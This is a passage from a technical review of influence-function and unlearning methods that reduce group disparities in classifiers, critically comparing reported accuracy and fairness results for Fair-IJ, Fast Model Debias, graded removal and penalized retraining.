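A moderator could shrink either gap by changing a random share of the program's decisions to "harmless". Every rate of flagging would then fall in the same proportion, and so would both gaps and the program's lead over chance. A fairness method should easily do better than this. For comparison, the last column gives the balanced accuracy that random overriding would leave after shrinking the gap as much as the edit did.

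| Trigger tokens | Gap the edit targets | Gap before → after | Balanced accuracy before → after | With random overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Odds | 0.150 → 0.019 | 59.9 → 52.8 | 51.3 |
| 8 | Odds | 0.141 → 0.019 | 59.1 → 52.6 | 51.2 |
| 10 | Odds | 0.150 → 0.027 | 59.3 → 54.5 | 51.7 |
| 4 | Parity | 0.170 → 0.008 | 59.9 → 55.2 | 50.5 |
| 8 | Parity | 0.157 → 0.002 | 59.1 → 56.4 | 50.1 |
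| 10 | Parity | 0.158 → 0.004 | 59.3 → 54.9 | 50.2 |

With 4 or 8 tokens, the equalized odds edit removes more than 70% of the classifier's lead over chance and beats random overriding by only about 1.5 points. The parity edits remove 30% to 48% of the lead. By comparison, the BERT edits beat random overriding by 3.4 to 8.3 points. The abstract's claim that the edit "does not substantially reduce the predictive performance" is fair for the two BERT classifiers without trigger tokens but wrong for T5.

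The way Sattigeri and colleagues chose the edit probably contributed to T5's poor result. Their search over k and the scaling factor ignored accuracy, so it could select an edit that made the model treat nearly every comment alike. The same search produced a much better result for BERT, so it can't be the whole explanation. Without standard deviations for T5 or a curve showing accuracy at intermediate settings, it is hard to say what else went wrong.

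The quadratic formula implies that stopping the edit earlier would preserve more accuracy. If it held even roughly for T5 with 4 tokens, applying half of the equalized odds edit would bring the gap down to about 0.085 and balanced accuracy to about 58. Many owners would prefer that to a gap of 0.019 and an almost useless classifier. The search had already produced predictions for every candidate on the validation set, so an owner could set a minimum balanced accuracy and choose the candidate with the smallest gap among those that meet it, without running the classifier again.

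### Weak base models

The unedited toxicity classifiers are only slightly better than chance. A classifier could score 58.4% by catching 17% of the toxic comments and flagging none of the harmless ones. Another could get the same score by catching 60% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagging 43% of the harmless ones, and neither would be much use to a moderator.

A likely reason is that Sattigeri and colleagues left BERT's weights frozen. The 92.2% accuracy that *Fairness Reprogramming* (2022) reports for an unedited model on CivilComments is plain accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model was any better than theirs at finding toxic comments. That model's parity gap was only 0.036, a seventh of the linear BERT classifier's. The gap may be smaller because the groups were different or because the model rarely flags anything.

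These base models have little accuracy to lose, so the trials don't show how much a strong toxicity classifier would lose. A classifier with 85% balanced accuracy might lose about 5 points from the parity edit, if it lost a similar share of its lead over chance as the linear classifier did. It might lose less if its extra accuracy comes from signals unrelated to the group.

### Who gained and who lost

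An owner would also want to know whose treatment changed. Suppose a program flags 30% of comments that mention Muslims and 5% of other comments. Flagging 5% of both or 30% of both would reduce the parity gap to zero. At 5%, people can discuss Islam with fewer of their comments removed, though the program may also let through more abuse aimed at Muslims. At 30%, the site removes six times as many of the other comments as before.

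Sattigeri and colleagues report the size of each gap but not the rates behind it. A parity gap of 0.246 means the base model flagged at least 24.6% of the comments in one group, but the gap of 0.011 after the edit is compatible with almost any rate. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the rates either, because it covers both groups together. Comments that mention Muslims are a small minority, so the model could get much worse on them with little effect on the score. The paper also gives only the gap that each edit targets, so the parity edit may have widened the equalized odds gap, or the equalized odds edit may have widened the parity gap.

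An influence-based edit may close the gap partly by treating the better-off group worse, as other methods often do. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) measured this effect for six methods, none of them an influence-based edit. On average, the privileged group's rate of positive predictions started at 0.489 and fell by 0.024 to 0.043, depending on the method. Its true positive rate, the share of people whose true label is positive who get a positive prediction, started at 0.704 and fell by 0.035 to 0.058. In the worst case, the true positive rate fell from 0.539 to 0.182.

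Narrowing the gap between groups sometimes lowers accuracy even for the worse-off group. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), the standard network was 83.8% accurate on its worst-off group in CelebA, with a gap of 6.8 points. A fairness penalty narrowed the gap to 5.9 points but also lowered that group's accuracy to 83.2%. The gap narrowed only because the better-off group's accuracy fell more. Of the 13 methods compared, 11 left the worst-off group with lower accuracy than the standard network did, and the other two improved it by no more than 0.13 points, less than the variation between runs.

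To check an edit in the same way, the owner calculates each group's true and false positive rates before and after it. These eight numbers come from predictions that the gap calculation already requires.

### Sparing accuracy when choosing points

Sattigeri and colleagues tried to protect accuracy when choosing which points to drop. Their loss-aware variant (section 2) drops a point only if a second influence score suggests that the point increases the validation loss as well as the gap. They saw no consistent benefit from this variant and published no figures for it.

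The quadratic formula may explain the disappointing result. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero, so every point's influence on that loss is also zero. The method therefore has to use the validation loss, whose gradient is small at a well-fitted model and depends a good deal on which cases are in the validation set. More importantly, the second score includes only the part of the increase in loss that is proportional to the edit. For a larger edit, the increase comes mostly from the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, which the score leaves out. Two points can each appear harmless by this score and still push the weights in the same high-curvature direction.

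The variant also has fewer points to use, because it requires both scores to be positive. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* found almost no relation between a point's effect on the gap and its effect on the test loss, so this requirement would exclude roughly half of the candidates. To close the gap as much as it could without the requirement, the method has to use points with lower scores or take a larger step.

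In the same study, Qiao and colleagues tested edits that drop points entirely, using Adult, a bank marketing dataset, CelebA and toxic comments. They removed the most harmful points until the gap stopped improving, and often found that the classifier became less accurate. They call this over-unlearning. They attribute it partly to dropping every selected point completely, even one that barely widens the gap, so that the classifier loses whatever else it had learned from that point. They warn that this can reverse the bias in some cases.

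### Later tests of the same kind of edit

A year later, three of Fair-IJ's inventors looked for a common framework for the different ways of reweighting training data to edit a model. Their paper, *Influence Based Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ghosh, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2023), mainly shows how the existing weighting schemes are related and how one might design new ones.

The closest thing to an independent rerun is Lev and Wilson's *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024). On Adult, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, ten times larger than the one Sattigeri and colleagues used, and averaged the results of ten experiments. They then made a single edit that dropped every training point with a positive influence score, as Proposition 3.1 recommends, instead of only the top k. They did the same for two regression tasks, predicting crime rates and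 medical expenses.

Lev and Wilson computed each edit twice, once with the Hessian and once with a version of the Fisher matrix that averages over the model's predicted labels instead of the recorded ones. The Fisher matrix requires only first derivatives and never has negative curvature. Both versions narrowed the disparity considerably "without substantial performance loss", and the Fisher version was faster. Like Sattigeri and colleagues, they show accuracy only in graphs. They also estimated the gap in the Adult dataset on the training data, so the edit may narrow it less for new people.

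The result supports the basic idea, since a different group obtained it with different software and a better-founded approximation of the curvature. But a model's owner may find it hard to repeat, because Lev and Wilson tuned the solver by hand for each dataset until both versions gave good results. With other settings, the Hessian version failed to both reduce the disparity and keep the model's performance.

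Changing the solver's number of steps or its divisor changes both the numerical precision of the solution and the edit itself, including how much it reduces the classifier's accuracy. Lev and Wilson used a Neumann series with 2,000 steps and, for Adult, a divisor of 500. This series recovers 98% of the correct answer in a direction with a curvature of 1, but only 4% where the curvature is 0.01. The solver thus shortens the edit, most of all in the flat directions, where moving the weights raises the loss least. This may have kept an edit that dropped every harmful point from going too far.

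## Trials of edits that use counterfactual pairs or graded removal

Fair-IJ scores training points by a gap between groups and removes the worst ones completely. Later methods changed both choices. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed edits based on counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the sensitive attribute. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaced complete removal with graded removal, which raises or lowers each point's weight by a calculated amount.

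### A bias measure based on pairs

Suppose the lender's classifier takes sex as an input. Fast Model Debias changes an applicant's recorded sex, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two predictions. If a woman's predicted probability of repayment is 0.60, and 0.68 when she is recorded as a man, she contributes 0.08. The counterfactual bias is the average over m people:

$$B(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,h_\theta(x_i, a_i) - h_\theta(x_i, \bar{a}_i)\,\right|$$

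Here $a_i$ is the person's sex, $\bar{a}_i$ is the opposite sex, and $x_i$ contains the other inputs. The owner edits the classifier only if B exceeds a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set to zero.

B doesn't count real differences between the groups, so it avoids the main drawback of demographic parity. But it also leaves out bias that acts through proxies. A classifier that rejects women because of their occupations has no counterfactual bias if changing the recorded sex alone doesn't change its predictions. On Adult, the base model's counterfactual bias for sex is only 0.0195, while the base networks that Sattigeri and colleagues trained on the same data had a demographic parity gap of 0.18. Most of the difference between predictions for men and women therefore probably comes from other inputs.

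For tabular data, the owner can get a counterfactual bias of exactly zero without editing the classifier, by always giving it the same value for sex. Chen and colleagues did not include this alternative in their comparison. It doesn't work for photographs, which have no separate input for gender, so their editing method is more useful there.

### Three update rules

Chen and colleagues describe three ways to change the weights. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the loss on training point $n$, and $\bar{g}_n$ the gradient on its counterpart with the other value of the sensitive attribute.

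| Update rule | Change to the weights | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Sum of $H^{-1}g_n$ over the most harmful training points | Influence scores for all training points |
| Swap | Sum of $H^{-1}(g_n - \bar{g}_n)$ over the most harmful training points | The scores and a counterpart for each chosen point |
| Outside pairs | Sum of $H^{-1}(g_i - \bar{g}_i)$ over pairs from other data | A few hundred pairs |

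The drop rule is Fair-IJ's edit with a different bias measure. The swap rule came from a small experiment with handwritten 3s and 8s, in which 95% of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual color. A logistic regression trained on them learned to rely on color. The training images that increased its bias most had the usual colors, and those that reduced it most were the exceptions. Swapping a harmful image for its counterpart replaces an image that has the usual color with an exception.

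The outside-pairs rule doesn't need scores, which are useful for finding a few harmful training points among tens of thousands, because the owner supplies the pairs and uses all of them. Chen and colleagues reason that the unwanted influence comes from the change in the sensitive attribute, and the owner can make the same change in new examples.

They say that this rule doesn't require access to the training data. However, the Hessian in their formula is an average over the training data, so the owner must have saved it or estimate it from other examples. All three formulas also omit the factor 1/N, as the Fair-IJ paper does, so the edited weights don't estimate what retraining would produce. Their Adult experiment has 26,904 people in the training data, so a single pair would move the weights as far as the influence formula predicts for 26,904 such swaps.

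The order within each pair matters too. Suppose a logistic regression predicts high income and has an input for sex, coded 1 for men and 0 for women. For the weight on sex, a man with a high income and a predicted probability of 0.7 has a gradient of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and his female counterpart has a gradient of 0 because her input is 0. If we ignore the other weights, the update lowers the weight on sex, which reduces the classifier's preference for men. But a man with a low income and a predicted probability of 0.2 has a gradient of +0.2, so the same update would raise that weight.

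The owner therefore has to start with people who fit the bias, in this case high-earning men and low-earning women, and subtract their counterparts, as Chen and colleagues do. Nothing in their formula stops the weight on sex from falling once it reaches zero, so another high-earning man would push it below zero and create a preference for women. The owner therefore has to choose the number of updates, like the step length in Fair-IJ. In their logistic regression tests on Adult, Chen and colleagues needed between 10 and 252 iterations, so the method can be closer to a short retraining run than to a single edit.

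### Results on income data

On the Adult dataset, Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and edited only its last layer, using outside pairs. The table includes the competing methods that came closest in accuracy. SenSR and SenSeI retrain the network to treat similar people alike, Reweigh uses influence scores to reweight the training data before retraining, and PP-IF adjusts the outputs.

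| Method | Accuracy (sex) | Bias (sex) | Accuracy (race) | Bias (race) | Seconds (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.40 | 0.0195 | 84.57 | 0.0089 | |
| Fast Model Debias | 81.89 | 0.0005 | 83.80 | 0.0013 | 2.5 |
| SenSeI | 83.91 | 0.0016 | 83.91 | 0.0015 | 692 |
| SenSR | 84.09 | 0.0049 | 84.09 | 0.0036 | 571 |
| Reweigh | 82.60 | 0.0051 | 82.97 | 0.0015 | 36 |
| PP-IF | 81.96 | 0.0027 | 82.37 | 0.0015 | 13 |

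Chen and colleagues write that their method, Fast Model Debias, achieved the best results in both accuracy and bias. The table supports this only for bias, since all four of these rival methods are more accurate when the sensitive attribute is sex, and two are more accurate when it is race. Fast Model Debias is much faster, but when the attribute is sex it loses 3.5 points of accuracy, which is more than a third of the base model's gain over predicting a low income for everyone.

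SenSeI removes 92% of the bias for sex and loses 1.5 points of accuracy. Fast Model Debias removes 97% but loses more accuracy, and the extra reduction doesn't explain the difference. If the loss grew with the square of the reduction, as the quadratic formula suggests, stopping the edit at 92% would still lose about 3.1 points. An owner who has 12 minutes to retrain would probably prefer SenSeI.

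The edit did much better on a logistic regression trained on the same data. It lowered the bias for sex from 0.0494 to 0.0006, while accuracy fell only from 82.59% to 82.32%. This may be because a logistic regression has a separate weight for sex. The last layer of a network receives mixtures of all the inputs, so removing the effect of sex also removes some useful information.

Another problem is that Chen and colleagues took the pairs from the test split, while the retraining methods used only training data. They say they split off 200 people for Adult, but their results table lists 500. If they left those people out of the final test, the accuracy figures are sound. They don't say whether they measured bias on the same pairs they used for the edit. If they did, the bias would look smaller than it would be for new people.

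### Results on photographs

The results on CelebA are much stronger. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network, to recognize blond hair, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and again edited only the last layer. LfF and LDR are retraining methods meant to stop a network from relying on misleading patterns. DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains the network to do well on the group where it performs worst.

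| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Counterfactual bias | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.36 | 94.90 | 0.4211 | |
| LfF | 81.24 | 93.52 | 0.2557 | 67,620 |
| LDR | 82.32 | 86.67 | 0.3126 | 24,180 |
| DRO | 84.36 | 92.90 | 0.3206 | 28,860 |
| Fast Model Debias | 87.15 | 93.41 | 0.0717 | 191 |

The edit takes about three minutes, compared with eight hours for DRO. The edit raises the worst group's accuracy by 40 points and lowers the average by 1.5. In a second task, predicting whether annotators had labeled a face attractive, the worst group's accuracy rose from 40.59% to 68.16% and the average rose from 77.42% to 80.99%.

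The comparison of running times is fair for someone who already has a trained network. But since the edit changes only the last layer, a natural baseline is refitting that layer on the same pairs, which should also be fast. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the influence formula and how much from having a few hundred well-chosen examples.

Those examples may also have affected the worst-group figure. For hair color, Chen and colleagues used 200 photographs from the test split, which they describe as 9,867 images. If blond men are as rare there as in the training data, the split contains only about 84 of them. Any pair that starts with a blond woman needs a blond man to match. If those men came from the test split and stayed in the final test, the edit could have used a large part of the group on which it was later scored.

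For CelebA, Chen and colleagues paired photographs of different people, matched by hair color and as many other attributes as possible, so the pairs aren't true counterfactuals. The counterfactual bias on CelebA therefore also includes differences between the faces that have nothing to do with gender.

### Comparing the update rules

Chen and colleagues compared the three rules on logistic regressions. The table shows the results for colored digits and for Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute.

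| Update rule | Digits: accuracy | Digits: bias | Digits: seconds | Adult: accuracy | Adult: bias | Adult: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.17 | 0.3735 | | 82.59 | 0.0494 | |
| Drop | 90.68 | 0.1182 | 36.87 | 82.34 | 0.0001 | 1,386 |
| Swap | 91.18 | 0.1023 | 39.63 | 82.52 | 0.0001 | 1,390 |
| Outside pairs | 90.42 | 0.1051 | 0.059 | 82.32 | 0.0006 | 0.0038 |

The swap rule is the most accurate in both cases, though the differences are small. The outside-pairs rule is about 360,000 times faster on Adult, but most of that speed gap is probably avoidable. Chen and colleagues say that scoring the training points takes a number of operations that grows with N times the cube of the number of weights, which would mean inverting the Hessian again for every point. One inverse-Hessian product is enough to score all of them (section 3), so an owner who still has the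 training data should be able to use the swap rule on a model this small without a long wait.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of layers they edited. They trained a network on images of ten digits, 99% of which were in their digit's usual color.

| Layers edited | Weights edited | Accuracy | Bias | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 51.34 | 0.4931 | |
| Last one | 1,000 | 71.19 | 0.2757 | 3.75 |
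| Last two | 11,000 | 74.18 | 0.3134 | 432.86 |
| Last three | 21,000 | 61.45 | 0.2949 | 496.44 |

Editing the second layer raises accuracy by three points but leaves more bias and takes over 100 times as long. Adding the third layer lowers accuracy by almost 13 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that influence estimates become less accurate when they cover several layers, which fits other tests of influence scores. The choice of layers matters less in an easier version where 95% of the digits have their usual color, and all three choices reach 86% to 87% accuracy.

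Fast Model Debias reached 80.04% in its main experiment, on what appears to be the same base model. That is higher than any row in this table, and the paper does not explain the difference. The number of pairs may be responsible, since accuracy kept rising up to about 5,000 pairs. Rebias, a retraining method, reached 80.41% but took 1,658 seconds, compared with 48 for Fast Model Debias.

Another experiment compared two bias measures as criteria for choosing edits. On colored digits, the classifier started with a demographic parity gap of 0.59. Edits chosen to reduce that gap lowered it to 0.40, while edits chosen to reduce counterfactual bias lowered it to 0.15. The result is encouraging, but color has no real connection to the digit in the test data, so the parity gap and the counterfactual bias have the same cause. On income data, where the groups' recorded outcomes differ, reducing one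 does not necessarily reduce the other.

Fast Model Debias had mixed results against methods that adjust the outputs. For sex on Adult, its equalized odds disparity was 0.046, compared with 0.002 for a method designed to equalize the odds, but it did better on counterfactual bias and demographic parity. However, the reported parity figures reach 0.73 for race, which is implausibly large for a difference in approval rates when the classifier is 83% accurate, so they may be a different measure.

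The method was also less convincing on language models. Chen and colleagues edited BERT and GPT-2 with pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, then measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. The ideal rate is 50%. For gender and religion, the rate moved closer to 50% in both models; for gender in BERT, it fell from 60.28% to 57.77%. For race, it moved slightly away from 50% in BERT and rose from 58.9% to 60.42% in GPT-2. The GPT-2 results for gender and race are identical to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error.

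### Why all-or-nothing removal overcorrects

Fast Model Debias still treats every chosen point or pair alike. Qiao and colleagues blame over-unlearning (section 5) partly on complete removal. That practice comes from privacy work, where people who ask a company to delete their data want all of it gone, but a fairness edit doesn't require complete removal.

On Adult, they found that about half of the training examples widen the gap. If the owner drops the worst 20%, most of the examples that widen the gap stay in the data at full weight, including some with almost the same scores as examples that were dropped. When Qiao and colleagues dropped more examples, the gap stopped narrowing once somewhere between 5% and 20% of the training data was gone, while accuracy kept falling.

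### Choosing the point weights

Graded removal gives each training point its own change in point weight, $\epsilon_n$. A change of −1 drops the point, −0.3 reduces its point weight to 0.7, and +0.3 raises it to 1.3. With $I_n$ for the point's influence on the gap and $J_n$ for its influence on the validation loss, and with signs as in section 2, the method solves

$$\min_{\epsilon}\;\sum_n I_n\epsilon_n + \lambda\sum_n \epsilon_n^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_n I_n\epsilon_n \ge -\Delta, \qquad \sum_n J_n\epsilon_n \le 0$$

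The first sum is the predicted change in the gap, and the second penalizes large changes in the point weights, with strength λ. Δ is the current gap, so the first constraint stops the edit from reducing the predicted gap below zero and reversing the disparity. The second constraint keeps the predicted validation loss from rising.

This is a quadratic program, and it has a direct solution. Let I and J be the lists of all the scores.

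| Constraints that limit the edit | Best change in the point weights |
|---|---|
| Neither | $-\dfrac{I}{2\lambda}$ |
| Overshoot only | $-\dfrac{\Delta}{\lVert I\rVert^2}\,I$ |
| Validation loss only | $-\dfrac{1}{2\lambda}\left(I - \dfrac{I\cdot J}{\lVert J\rVert^2}J\right)$ |
| Both | $-\Delta\,\dfrac{\lVert J\rVert^2 I - (I\cdot J)J}{\lVert I\rVert^2\lVert J\rVert^2 - (I\cdot J)^2}$ |

In the simplest case, each point weight changes in proportion to the point's score. If the edit would overshoot, the formula scales all the changes down together. If it would raise the validation loss, the formula subtracts the component of I parallel to J. Earlier, Sattigeri and colleagues had decided against searching over all possible point weights because it would take too long. The formula makes that search unnecessary, and Qiao and colleagues report that calculating the weights adds less than 0.03%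 to the running time.

The four borrowers of section 2 show what changes. Dropping both borrowers who repaid moved θ from 0.30 to 0.15, but retraining without them gave θ = 0. Graded removal can also halve the gap, with λ at about 0.089 and no limit on the validation loss:

| Borrower (x, y) | Influence score | New point weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.03 | 1.17 |
| (1, 1) | +0.07 | 0.61 |
| (2, 0) | −0.12 | 1.68 |
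| (2, 1) | +0.08 | 0.55 |

The edit again gives θ = 0.15, and retraining with these point weights gives θ = 0.160, so the edit is now a good estimate of retraining. The changes are spread over all four borrowers, and the curvature of the loss stays much closer to its original value.

Graded removal may also preserve accuracy for a reason that Qiao and colleagues do not discuss. If neither constraint limits the edit, substituting the formula for $\epsilon_n$ into the influence formula gives

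$$\delta = -\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\,H^{-1}F\,H^{-1}\nabla M, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n g_n^T$$

F is the empirical Fisher matrix from section 3. If F is roughly proportional to the Hessian, F and one of the inverse Hessians nearly cancel, and the edit moves the weights along $-H^{-1}\nabla M$. This direction raises the training loss least for a given reduction in the smooth gap (section 5).

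The constraints offer less protection than they seem to because both use the same linear approximation as Fair-IJ, so the actual gap can still overshoot. The limit on the validation loss also ignores the curvature term, which accounts for most of the loss after a large edit. The program doesn't limit individual point weights either. In the simplest case, a score larger than 2λ makes the point weight negative, and training with that weight would reward the classifier for getting the example wrong.

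Qiao and colleagues include the factor of 1/N in the edit but omit it from the scores, which are therefore N times too large. When the overshoot constraint applies, an edit that follows the printed equations would close only 1/N of the gap, or a thousandth of it with 1,000 training examples. Their software presumably corrects for this.

### Results with nine unlearning methods

Qiao and colleagues applied graded removal to nine existing unlearning methods, running two of them, gradient ascent and fine-tuning, as one procedure. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted examples, and fine-tuning continues training on the rest. Other methods use influence functions, the Fisher matrix or a second network as a teacher. The point weights can be used in all nine because each method sums contributions from individual examples. For large models, where the inverse Hessian is hard to estimate,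 the owner can replace it with a constant and take several weighted gradient steps.

The trials used a logistic regression and a small network on four datasets (Adult, a bank marketing dataset, CelebA and toxic comments), and ResNet-18 on CelebA. Every method had 30 passes through the data. Graded removal reduced the disparity more than complete removal in every comparison in the main experiment. In some cases the classifier also became more accurate than the base model, which the paper calls a "free lunch".

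Edits most often reduced disparity without lowering accuracy when the dataset was small, including when logistic regressions were trained on only 1,000 people. On larger datasets, accuracy sometimes fell slightly. Qiao and colleagues suspect accumulated errors, but the curvature term that their constraint ignores could also be responsible.

The results appear only in graphs, so the size of the improvements is hard to judge. Unlike complete removal, graded removal can raise point weights as well as lower them, and it takes the validation loss into account. An owner therefore can't tell from these trials whether the grading itself helps or whether most of the benefit comes from the accuracy constraint. Qiao and colleagues also say that their settings may not be the best for each method. The study has since appeared at a conference, as Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Erasure*,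 with the same main conclusions.

### Birds, objects and faces

Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, compared Fast Model Debias with other unlearning methods on ResNet-18 networks. Each dataset had a different bias:

- In a collection of 200 bird species, some species appear mostly in photographs taken from a distance, so the network can use distance as a clue.
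- In CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of ten kinds of objects and animals, they added a red square to half of the training images of birds.
- In CelebA, many more of the smiling people in the training data are women than men.

Each dataset has a chosen set of examples to forget, such as the birds with red squares. The table shows test accuracy and the change in the demographic parity gap, where a negative change is an improvement. LoRA trains small matrices added to the network, and SCRUB trains a copy of the network to disagree with the original on the examples to forget.

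| Method | Birds: accuracy | Birds: gap | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: gap | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.7 | | 85.5 | | 94.2 | |
| Retraining without the examples | 63.0 | −94.5% | 75.7 | −83.3% | 92.3 | +29.6% |
| Fast Model Debias | 65.1 | −94.9% | 80.4 | +34.7% | not run | |
| Gradient ascent | 64.4 | −93.8% | 78.3 | +9.5% | 50.9 | −97.4% |
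| LoRA | 57.5 | −88.5% | 79.0 | −30.3% | 88.3 | +11.8% |
| SCRUB | 45.7 | −91.9% | 84.7 | −22.1% | 91.0 | −57.6% |

On birds, Fast Model Debias reduced the gap most and had the best accuracy of any method, though its accuracy was still 13.6 points below the base model's. On CIFAR-10, it widened the gap by a third. Aylapuram and colleagues explain that covering the red square in the biased images may have led the network to use the square's absence as a new shortcut.

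These results are weak evidence about the original method, because Aylapuram and colleagues changed it. For CIFAR-10 they fine-tuned the network on the covered images, with an extra loss term meant to stop it from relying on the square, instead of updating the weights with an inverse Hessian. For birds they fine-tuned the final layer on photographs with an even mix of distances. The original method's main advantage is its speed, but their version was slower than retraining, at 249 seconds against 222 on birds and 296 against 210 on CIFAR-10.

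They did not run it on CelebA because they saw no easy way to construct counterfactual photographs. Chen and colleagues had handled the same problem by matching photographs of different people, with good results. Matching takes more work and requires many labeled attributes, but their results show that the method can be applied to face images.

The CelebA column also shows that the gap alone can be misleading. Gradient ascent nearly eliminated it, but the network's accuracy at detecting smiles fell to 50.9%, about the same as random guessing. This network still ranked first on Aylapuram and colleagues' combined score for fairness, accuracy, forgetting, privacy and speed. Retraining without the chosen examples, which unlearning methods are designed to approximate, widened the gap by 30%. Even a perfect approximation would therefore have made this classifier less fair, so the choice of examples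 can matter more than how accurately a method removes them. The study gives no standard deviations, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Examples that are hard to forget

The main targets of a fairness edit can also be the hardest examples to unlearn. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on three image collections in which almost every training image fits a misleading pattern. In one, waterbirds nearly always appear against water and landbirds against land. They then tried to make each network forget a whole class.

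Gradient ascent quickly made the network forget the exceptions but had less effect on the typical images. After unlearning on the bird collection, the network still recognized about 36% of the forgotten class's training images with the usual background, but only 7% of those with the other background. At one stage, the network became more accurate on the exceptions in the class it was supposed to forget. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the network mainly unlearned the background. To check this, they trained a simple classifier to identify the background from the network's internal representation, and the classifier did much worse after the unlearning than before.

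One method updates different weights for typical and atypical images. It separates them by how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly, since it usually rises less for typical images. Recognition of the forgotten class in the bird training data fell to 7%, compared with 18% for the best existing method and zero for retraining.

Kwon and colleagues wanted to erase a class, whereas a fairness edit is meant to keep the class and erase the shortcut. This kind of "failed" forgetting might therefore be an advantage in a fairness edit. It would still be wrong to describe the edited classifier as one that had never seen the chosen examples.

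The finding also suggests why swapping examples may work better than dropping them. A network that has learned a misleading pattern predicts typical examples well, so each has a small gradient and removing it hardly changes the weights. Exceptions to the pattern have larger gradients. In their experiment with 3s and 8s, Chen and colleagues also found that the images that reduced bias had more influence than those that increased it. Adding an exception should therefore correct the classifier more than removing a typical example.

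## Comparison with retraining under a fairness penalty

An owner who is able to retrain can make the gap part of what training minimizes. Penalized training looks for the weights with the lowest value of

$$L(\theta) + \lambda M(\theta)$$

L is the average training loss and M is the smooth version of the gap. The strength λ sets how much extra loss the owner will accept for a smaller gap. Setting λ = 0 gives the base model.

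For the four borrowers of section 2, the loss has a curvature of 5 and the gap M equals θ as long as θ is positive, so a penalty of strength λ moves the best θ from 0.30 to 0.30 − λ/5. A strength of 0.75 gives θ = 0.15, the same classifier as the edit, and a strength of 1.5 closes the gap. Any higher strength leaves θ at zero, because M is an absolute value and would grow again if θ became negative, whereas too large an edit can push θ below zero.

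### Three penalties

Sattigeri and colleagues compared their edit with three penalties. The simplest, gap regularization, uses M as the penalty. *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) derives this penalty's effect on a linear classifier with a simplified loss. The base model's weights point from the average negative example toward the average positive one. The penalty subtracts the part of that direction that also separates the two groups, removing more of it as λ grows until almost none is left.

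Gap regularization tends to work better on the training data than on new people. On Adult, Chuang and Mroueh found that it beat their own penalty, FairMixup, on the training set and lost to it on the test set. FairMixup blends a member of one group with a member of the other in proportions t and 1 − t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the average prediction μ(t) for the blends moves from one group's average to the other's, and the penalty is the total distance it travels:

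$$\int_0^1 \left|\frac{d\mu}{dt}\right| dt$$

If the average prediction rises from 0.30 to 0.50 along the way and then falls to 0.32, the gap is only 0.02 but the penalty is 0.38. For photographs and text, the method can blend the network's internal representations instead of the inputs.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) later evaluated FairMixup by a different standard, multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups. Training on blended examples improved multicalibration, but FairMixup's penalty and group balancing made it worse.

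M has a weakness that the third penalty, HGR, addresses. Chuang and Mroueh describe a classifier that gives 60% of one group a probability of 1 and the rest 0, and gives everyone in the other group 0.6. Both averages are 0.6, so M is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier approves 60% of one group and all of the other. HGR is named after the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi correlation, which would detect this disparity. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) explains that this is the highest correlation two variables can have after each is transformed in any way. According to *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019), it is zero only if the variables are independent. In this example it is 1, because the predicted probability reveals each person's group.

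The correlation is hard to compute exactly, so *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) penalizes a differentiable upper bound, estimated on small batches of training data. The penalty also works for sensitive attributes that don't divide people into clear groups, such as financial status.

### The first step of penalized training

At the penalized optimum, the gradient of L + λM is zero. If λ is small, the optimum lies close to the base model, where the gradient of L is already zero. A small change δ in the weights makes that gradient about Hδ and leaves ∇M almost unchanged, so

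$$H\delta + \lambda\nabla M \approx 0 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \delta \approx -\lambda H^{-1}\nabla M = -\lambda r$$

An owner who runs Fair-IJ therefore has the first step of penalized training once they compute r, before choosing any points to drop. The only difference is that penalized training normally measures the gap on the training data, while Fair-IJ measures it on the validation set.

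Section 5 showed that moving along −r lowers the smooth gap with the smallest rise in training loss, to a first approximation. An edit built from dropped points can at best match it. Let G be the sum of the dropped points' gradients. For the same reduction in the gap,

$$\frac{\text{rise in loss from dropping points}}{\text{rise in loss from moving along } -r} = \frac{(G^{T}H^{-1}G)\,(\nabla M^{T}H^{-1}\nabla M)}{(G^{T}H^{-1}\nabla M)^{2}}$$

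By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if G is a multiple of ∇M. In the example from section 5, ∇M is (1, 1) and the curvatures are 4 and 0.4. If the dropped points' gradients add up to (−6, −1), the edit raises the loss about twice as much as necessary. The ratio uses only vectors that Fair-IJ already computes, so an owner can calculate it with three dot products, although it is only as accurate as the inverse-Hessian products.

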